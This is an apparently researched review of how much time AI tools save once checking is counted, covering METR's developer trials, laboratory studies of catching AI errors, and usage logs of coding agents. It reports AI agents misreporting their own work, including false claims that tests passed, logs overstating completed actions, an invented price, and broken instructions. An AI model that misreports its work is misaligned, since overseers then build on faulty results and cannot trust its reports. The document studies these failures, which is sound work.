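Lijo reproduced the 19% from METR's data, then calculated that total hours rose by 24% after the same correction. That figure is higher mainly because times varied more with AI, and very long tasks count heavily in a total. With a method designed for small numbers of developers, the interval around the 19% runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero. It isn't possible to tell from the data how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Lijo calculated that AI could have saved time on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

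Becker and colleagues found some evidence that the developers' expertise helped explain the slowdown. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and one developer compared it to a new contributor. AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, a third or more. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later AI systems.

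### Why checking doesn't explain the slowdown

METR also had the developers record their screens, and staff labelled the developers' activity at intervals of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Separate data from Cursor showed that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In a survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

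Dividing 9% by 19% doesn't give the share of the slowdown due to reviewing, because the 9% is a share of the time spent with AI and the 19% is the difference between two totals. In the 100-minute example, 9% of the 119 minutes is about 11 minutes. If reviewing had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, eight more than by hand.

The extra work has to account for the time the AI saved as well as the 19-minute increase in the example task. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI. If this saved 20 minutes on the example task, other activities must have added 39 minutes to bring the total to 119. Reviewing and waiting together come to about 15 minutes, so most of the added time would have to come from other activities, such as prompting, testing or sitting idle.

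Poor output can take up time under several of these labels. A developer who rejects a suggestion has already prompted the AI, waited, read the code and perhaps tested it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI.

The trial separately timed the corrections that other developers requested when reviewing the code. Making them took an average of 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The projects had strict standards and the submitted code looked similar in quality either way, so the extra time doesn't seem to have produced visibly better work.

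### Felt and measured speed

The developers reported their time fairly accurately. On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% when calculated from the times they reported and 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings. They misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI.

One possible reason is that AI can make work easier without making it quicker. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, although another noticed no difference. The developers were about as optimistic after the trial as before it, so practice didn't correct their mistake.

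Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about newer tools. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value when AI lets people quickly finish tasks that hardly needed doing, such as making an attractive dashboard for a researcher's data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

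The 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points comes from 16 people using older tools, so it can't be used to correct these answers by subtraction. Someone who reports tripling their speed may be exaggerating a gain that is still large. But the gap means that confident reports from experienced users aren't enough to establish even whether AI saves them time.

Doctors may misjudge their time savings too. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study without random assignment, doctors used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most doctors said they saved hours a week. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the logs covered only heavy users and the doctors were describing record-keeping outside clinic hours.

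### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why it didn't trust them.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
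|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the 18% as an established productivity gain. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

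The main problem was that the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks.

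One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose someone has one task like that and nine others that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%. If she submits only the nine, the trial records a saving of 5%. With the tenth included, her total falls from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 50%. (If she would never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task, though, she hasn't really gained the other 18.)

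METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound for these developers. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for the tasks and developers missing from the data. It gives them as much weight as those in the data and assumes their gains were unusually large, using the developer with the largest gain as a guide. This gives a speed-up of 20%. The author chose values to favour AI and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess. It is still far below the threefold gain in METR's survey, although developers who refused to take part may have gained more than anyone who did.

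METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people whatever they thought of AI. For future trials, it is considering paying more over shorter periods and giving everyone fixed tasks. Another option is to have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but developers who rely on AI would be even less likely to sign up.

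### Timing several agents at once

Agents created another problem for the follow-up, because developers could work on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer starts agents on three tasks at nine o'clock, moves between them, and finishes all three at ten. Each task would have taken her 50 minutes by hand. If she records an hour for each, she will appear 20% slower with AI, even though she finished two and a half hours of work in one hour, a saving of 60%.

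She could instead record only the minutes she spent on each task, but she would have to remember them after an hour of switching back and forth. Some of METR's developers said this was difficult.

METR (2026) tried counting people's working time directly, using 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counted only once, however many agents were running. This avoids double-counting time, but it misses some checking, since a person who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing may get no working time for it. It can also overcount, because a person who types one line and then leaves gets the full ten minutes.

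An AI model then estimated how long the successful work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. For the seven staff members, the ratio of the two times ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because the model tended to give longer times than people did and some of the tasks weren't worth doing by hand. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This pattern suggests that trials with one task at a time may understate the savings, though it doesn't prove that running more agents saves time. Timing a whole batch of tasks would avoid the problem, provided that access to AI for the batch is assigned at random.

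### Refusing to work without AI

Some developers' refusal to take part may be evidence that AI helps. METR offered to pay them for work on tasks they chose from their own projects. A developer who declines 20 hours of this work because half of it would be without AI gives up $1,000. People rarely turn down money to keep a tool that makes their work harder, and experienced developers know their own work better than an outside researcher does.

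In the first trial, AI slowed developers down on average, yet 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Inferring a time saving from that choice would probably have been wrong. The later refusals to work without AI are stronger evidence, because turning down paid work is a bigger sacrifice than continuing to use an editor. But people who overestimate how much time AI saves them will also overestimate what they lose without it.

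Habit could explain some of the refusals. One developer in the follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Bowley describes the developers as reliant on AI. If some of them had lost practice in coding by hand, AI would save them time compared with their current speed by hand, but less compared with their former speed. Becker and colleagues mention this as a possible reason heavy users might appear to gain more.

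Others may find the work more comfortable with AI. Their refusal would then be weaker evidence that AI saves time, but it would still suggest a benefit, because net burden includes strain as well as time. If a task takes ten minutes longer with AI but leaves the developer much less tired, she may reasonably prefer it. Research on medical scribes suggests that AI can provide such relief. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomised trial in which two AI scribes both improved clinicians' well-being, and one also reduced their task load.

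The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because answers varied enormously and it had an AI model estimate the salaries. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so what they would pay may not match what the tools are worth. METR suggests repeating the survey and taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully.

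The refusals are therefore fairly good evidence that these developers find work with AI better overall, but we can learn little from them about how many minutes it saves.

### Trials in other occupations

Some of the clearest evidence on checking AI output comes from clinical research. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 coordinators extracted information from medical trial protocols into spreadsheets. For one protocol they started with an empty sheet, and for another they reviewed and corrected a sheet that AI had filled in. With AI, the median time per protocol fell from 150 minutes to 90, and the mean fell by 47 minutes to about 121.

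Coordinators using AI spent nearly all of their time verifying and correcting its work, but the typical coordinator still saved an hour. The experiment was small, and the measured time excluded any prompting and waiting because the AI had filled in the sheets beforehand.

Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested Figma Make, which turns written requests into designs. All four researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, but an outside firm ran the sessions. The firm randomly gave half of 50 designers and half of 50 product managers access to the tool. Participants edited a social media app to match a picture, and the clock stopped only when a moderator confirmed that the design matched. The recorded time therefore included repeated prompts, manual repairs and delays when the tool failed to produce an editable design.

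People with the tool took about 20% less time, averaged over the three tasks. Product managers saved about 23 minutes in total. Designers saved three minutes in one statistical model and seven and a half in another. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and only barely. As with METR's developers, experts seem to have had less to gain, although designers saved time on the most complex task.

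Stewart and colleagues timed only the tasks that people completed. Access to the tool raised the share of product managers who finished the hardest task by an estimated 38 percentage points, so those who finished without it were probably more skilled. This would make the saving look smaller than it was. But a finished picture makes checking much easier than in ordinary design work, where the designer has to decide whether the result is good.

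Saving time on one part of a job doesn't always shorten the whole job. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* simulated primary-care appointments with and without AI scribes. With the scribes, the share of the appointment spent on documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2%. Whole appointments were also shorter on average, even including the extra time spent reviewing and editing the AI's notes, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

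Lijo describes an earlier trial, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, that measured consultants' mistakes as well as their time. They chose one task because GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and got it right 70.6% of the time. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes to correct, which is longer than the original task. In another trial, doctors with AI took about two minutes longer per case but reasoned better, so comparing times alone would make the consultants' assistant look more useful than the doctors'.

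People who are still learning can finish a task sooner with AI but learn less from it. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, developers learning an unfamiliar programming library took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a larger time difference, with averages of 16.4 minutes with AI and 24.1 without, but didn't test it for statistical significance. The students without AI remembered more. In Anthropic's trial, the gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, so people who learn with AI may later find it harder to spot mistakes in the code it gives them.

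## Laboratory studies of finding errors in AI output

Timed trials measure how long people take with AI, but usually not how many mistakes they miss. Laboratory studies can measure both, because researchers know which outputs are wrong. In two detailed studies from 2026, people checking an agent's work missed roughly a third to three-fifths of the errors, depending on the tasks and the display.

### Why checking differs from making

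A caseworker who writes a letter generally knows when it is finished, but when she checks a draft it is much less clear when she can stop, because she doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, draws this contrast in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation. She calls the time and mental energy that checking takes the "verification burden", a term from information systems research. She traces it to a problem that David Woods, another cognitive engineer, described in 1985, in which automation takes over practical authority for the work but a person remains responsible for it.

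Making something also teaches people things that reading it doesn't. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. Text also seems more likely to be true when it is easy to read, as AI output usually is. If the checker finds an error, she has to correct it and check again, and people are less likely to fix a mistake when that takes a lot of work. If she finds no errors, she has made no visible progress.

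But checking output is sometimes easier than producing it. The coordinators who corrected AI-filled spreadsheets spent nearly all their time checking and still typically saved an hour, presumably because they could compare each entry with the trial protocol. A checker who has nothing to compare the output with must work out at least part of the answer herself.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes this kind of double work among developers reading code. AI help increased their workload regardless of their experience or the code's length, because they still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's account with their own. Developers who knew the programming language well read more efficiently without AI, but the workload AI added was not noticeably smaller for them than for others.

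### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a defect. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

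Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the study has results. Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. The 10.8 minutes include the repair, so the extra checking took less than five minutes. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped those who didn't fix the defect, because many of them were running tests that couldn't reveal it.

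In one task, the program had to subtract refunds from a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
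| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking on 65 of the 71 tasks, so an evaluator who recorded only whether people checked would have found almost nothing wrong. Some participants just told the agent to check its own code. Activity was also a poor measure of how well people checked. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they missed one. They may have been reading and thinking during that time.

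Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second round. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but were better at recognizing a defect in the second. In Huang and colleagues' model of checking, this looks more like an increase in reliability than in effort. The improvement may not carry over to ordinary work, since one participant said the first results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

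Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had left a defect unfixed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's ratings with that person's own average. In a survey, asking workers whether they checked a result more carefully than usual might therefore be more informative than asking how sure they are of it.

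### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web. The agent lists its planned steps and actions, with explanations, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

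In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, although the cart contained only two. Ten of the 12 results for the aquarium were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent did not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

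Participants found the log long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. A made-up price may take up only one line among dozens that record routine clicks, yet change the final answer. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out that line.

The second study tested three shorter displays. The Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes and arrows. The Citation display was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had completed. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

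| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the Specification display but took over two minutes longer per answer. The comparison is rough because each display was used with different tasks, and the times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

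The reasons participants gave help explain why the Flowchart did badly. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed sensible, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a display that emphasizes the plan gives people little chance to notice the error.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked the Specification to the full log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one.

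The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display scored two points higher because participants mistakenly rejected fewer correct answers. Catching an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, 41 seconds less than with the ordinary one. But when people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

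The ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's log even when it was wrong, so participants saw a green tick beside requirements that the log wrongly recorded as met. A checklist is much more useful when it is based on more than the agent's own account.

Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Redoing the task also removes much of the reason to use an agent, and several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

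### Unstated assumptions and changing criteria

Some of the errors in the aquarium task came from the agent's choices and assumptions rather than from incorrect facts. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, so its total could be wrong for a family from Seattle even if every price in the log was accurate. Only two participants noticed this assumption.

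The agent was inconsistent about whether the user lived in Washington. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which listed all its prices on one page, it assumed the user was a resident, but for the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it assumed the user was not. Someone who had carefully checked the museum result would have had no reason to expect a different assumption the next time.

A list of assumptions helps with this, and several participants praised it. Having the agent ask about each choice in advance would be more reliable but would hand a lot of the work back to the user. A list can also be incomplete, and two participants worried that something was missing when the list was short or empty.

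People also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added items to their food order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once the agent had finished. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". An evaluator with a fixed answer key would count the missing recipe as a residual error, although the participant had accepted the omission. A user who changes her goal may also have to recheck work she has already approved.

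### Highlights, ranked evidence and suggested answers

A good display can reduce both effort and errors. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) tested ways of presenting evidence to people who were checking claims. People checked 94% of claims successfully after reading an average of 2.48 sentences when the evidence was ranked, compared with 74% after reading 3.85 sentences when they got a selection of evidence. The reduction in effort is measured in sentences read, not time, and it depends on the system ranking the right evidence highly.

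Other aids make checking faster but riskier. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had AI models highlight the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. The average time to check an answer fell from 62 seconds to 47. The highlights helped people recognize correct answers but also tended to make them accept wrong ones. A likely reason is that a highlight shows that the answer mentions a fact, not that the reasoning about it is sound. Average accuracy also rose, so an employer who looked only at speed and average accuracy would miss this drawback.

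*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 35,613 judgements by 416 people. The questions included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by agents. Some people answered without help, while others chose from three answers suggested by Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short reason. The researchers combined three people's answers to each question.

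| | Without help | With three suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right, questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with suggestions did better on the questions Sonnet got right and worse on those it got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions, so in every 1,000, people without help would correct about 127 of its errors and people with suggestions only about 71. In one set of questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one, even though they couldn't see which was Sonnet's first choice.

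In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. This had much the same effect. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

Citations give people something to check an answer against, but they still have to open the source, find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Even experts find this laborious. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers, of whom 88% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking the citations in papers and 47% said checking took substantial mental effort. A participant in the web-agent studies also complained that citations keep users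 on the agent's path, when other websites might give a different answer.

### Whether inspection tools reduce the work or move it

Inspection tools go further than citations by showing users how a system reached its answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built one for food scientists. Its chatbot answers questions using a database of foods, chemicals and diseases that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

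In an initial observation, five graduate students used a plain version of the chatbot, with tables of evidence beside the chat and some planted errors. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for entries that matched it. One student skipped checking whenever the answer was what they expected.

VArify reverses the order by showing a summary of the evidence first and hiding the answer until the user ticks a box to say she has reviewed the summary. She can then explore a diagram of the evidence, open the source sentences, correct how the system interpreted her question and run it again.

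Six food scientists tried VArify. One was puzzled by how few results a question about heart disease returned, and found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Correcting the term produced more results. The same participant doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, and learned from the source that researchers had injected it into them. The tool made the source of both problems easier to trace, but the participant had to know enough about food science to be suspicious.

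Lee and colleagues didn't measure time or workload, so their study doesn't show whether such tools reduce the effort of checking or only redistribute it. Either is plausible. A direct link to the source sentence can save a researcher from searching the literature. But besides the answer, she now has to check the system's interpretation of her question, its searches and its database entries. If she corrects one of these, the system writes a new answer that she also has to check, and her correction may be wrong too.

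VArify's effect on net burden probably depends on what the user would have done without it. If she would have read the papers herself, it may save her an afternoon. If she would have accepted the chatbot's answer unchecked, it adds work, which is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors. To find out, researchers would have to time people from question to accepted answer, with and without the tool, and count the errors left at the end.

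Inspection can't reveal relevant facts that the system didn't retrieve and the user doesn't know about. Participants had the same problem with the web agent. One said they were trusting it to have searched thoroughly and could check only whether particular facts were right.

### Low stakes, short sessions and frequent errors

People in these experiments had unusually good reason to look for errors. Half the answers in the final web-agent study were wrong, and the agent's code was defective in two-thirds of the Python tasks. Errors are often much rarer at work, where people may miss a larger share of them, as they did with rare targets in the image-labelling experiments. Feigh adds that people may gradually become less vigilant when automation usually works well.

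Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that users can quickly become less careful after an AI succeeds. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference may not replicate. If it does, users of more reliable agents will see fewer failures that remind them to be careful.

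Low stakes probably had the opposite effect. One programmer said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the task were serious. A developer whose mistake could shut down a hospital's computers might well find more than 28 of 71 defects. The miss rates in these studies could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary work, depending on which effect is stronger.

The web-agent and VArify sessions each lasted about an hour, too short to show what happens to someone who reviews AI drafts every day for months. These studies also didn't time the same tasks without AI, so they can't show whether checking cancels out the time AI saves.

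Participants also had little choice about whether to check, because judging the output was the assignment. At work, people can accept the output without checking it, as many users of real agents do when a prompt asks for their approval. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes an experiment closer to this situation. Participants work on a literature review with AI output that may contain invented citations and misleading conclusions. Some have more time pressure than others, and system logs record whether they verify anything.

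## Records of assistants and agents in use

Unlike laboratory studies, usage records cover people's own work, sometimes over months and across hundreds of thousands of sessions. The software saves them automatically, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But they show only what people did, and most actions have more than one plausible explanation.

| Record | Possible burden | Another explanation |
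|---|---|---|
| Many messages in one conversation | Re-explaining | A bigger task |
| A rephrased request | The AI misunderstood | The user changed her mind |
| Edits to a draft | Correcting errors | Personal style |
| Rejected output | Wasted prompting and reading | The user was comparing options |
| An interruption | The agent went wrong | The user already had what she needed |
| An approval | Reading and judging a proposed step | A click without reading |
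| Time on screen | Checking | A phone call with the document open |

Few of these records measure how much time users spend. A log can show that a user sent three corrections, but it usually doesn't show how long she spent finding out they were needed.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.)

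Experience seems to reduce the burden on users if one counts approvals, but increase it if one counts interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. A beginner who has just approved a command has little reason to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day.

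Users don't always interrupt an agent to fix a problem. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

Anthropic's staff intervened in the agent's work 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved than that staff stopped bothering to correct it. But Claude classified which tasks succeeded, and staff may have started using the agent for different tasks.

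Approvals are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they clearly read some of what it shows them. Most permission requests are probably for routine commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too. But when 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted, clearly dangerous command, only about one in seven rejected it, so an approval is poor evidence that the user checked the request.

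Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. An analyst who compared July with September would probably find far fewer approvals in September, whether or not people spent less time checking the finished work.

### Corrections in coding sessions

Researchers outside the AI companies rely on developers who agree to publish their sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, with data up to September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something didn't work.

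The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the opposite in its own data, possibly because it counted questions differently. Answering a question also takes effort, but it may save the user a longer correction later.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found a much lower rate, about one breakdown for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions. More than two-thirds of those sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, so much of the gap must come from how the two studies counted. Tang and colleagues counted each breakdown once, however many messages the developer spent on it, and discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence. Baumann and colleagues labelled every message, which tracks the user's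 effort more closely but the number of things that went wrong less closely.

In 90.5% of the breakdowns, the developer lost effort or trust but the software suffered no damage. An employer who recorded only serious incidents would miss nearly all of these breakdowns. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of breakdowns, misread the developer's intention in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%. Some breakdowns fell into several categories. Breakdowns per message became rarer over time, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. A false report that the tests have passed can be especially harmful, because the developer may build on the work before discovering the problem.

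Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of breakdowns. In 91.5% of those resolved cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. The 3% doesn't show that agents rarely catch their own mistakes, because the study counted a breakdown only if the developer objected. The sample therefore excludes mistakes that the agent fixed before anyone complained and errors that developers quietly fixed in their editors.

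In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a version the developer saved to the project, up from 44.3% in the April release of the data. The agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. The number of projects more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, and 55.9% when they wrote some of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Their automated security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, and 0.15 in code that users and agents wrote together. That makes less scrutiny the more plausible explanation, although the projects may have differed and the scan detects only security flaws.

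The published dataset leaves out sessions that developers gave up on without saving any of the agent's output. An AI model rated the success of the recorded sessions at an average of 73 out of 100. If a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the true average would be about 59. The measure of session length also excludes pauses of more than two minutes, so it misses some silent reading, as METR's ten-minute windows did.

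A company that runs an agent can see the sessions people give up on. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices at the task failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A novice who gives up after two messages leaves a shorter and calmer record than an expert who corrects the agent ten times and succeeds.

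Measured success can depend on whether users confirm that the work is right. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, but user confirmation was one accepted form of evidence, and Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to give it.

### Re-explaining in chat logs

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, classes one student's message, "no i mean without using boolean", as a repair because ChatGPT had misread the request. It puts "write that in simpler words" in a separate category for follow-up requests. The distinction is sensible, but a student who has to ask for simpler words after every answer is also doing extra work.

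Repairs and follow-ups are common after a user's first message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users reacted to the previous answer in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Few of these reactions were praise, and in most, users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing.

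These results come from old models and very few conversations. Counting the same thing in a million conversations requires software that can recognize it. Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models probably do better, but a published rate of re-explaining means little unless the software that counted it has been tested this way.

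Even when a message is correctly identified as a correction, the assistant may not have made an error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone asking the same question. The rest included personal preferences, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That message should count as a compliance cost because the user had to supply the context, but not as an error, because the first recipe wasn't wrong.

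Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a model could fix an answer without the user's correction. They took 1,000 answers that had received generally applicable feedback and asked newer models to improve them. The larger model addressed the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and in 89% with it. If the assistant had reviewed its own answer first, many users might not have had to send a correction, though others had information that the model needed. These percentages are rough because the AI judge that scored the improvements agreed only weakly with human ratings on the real conversations.

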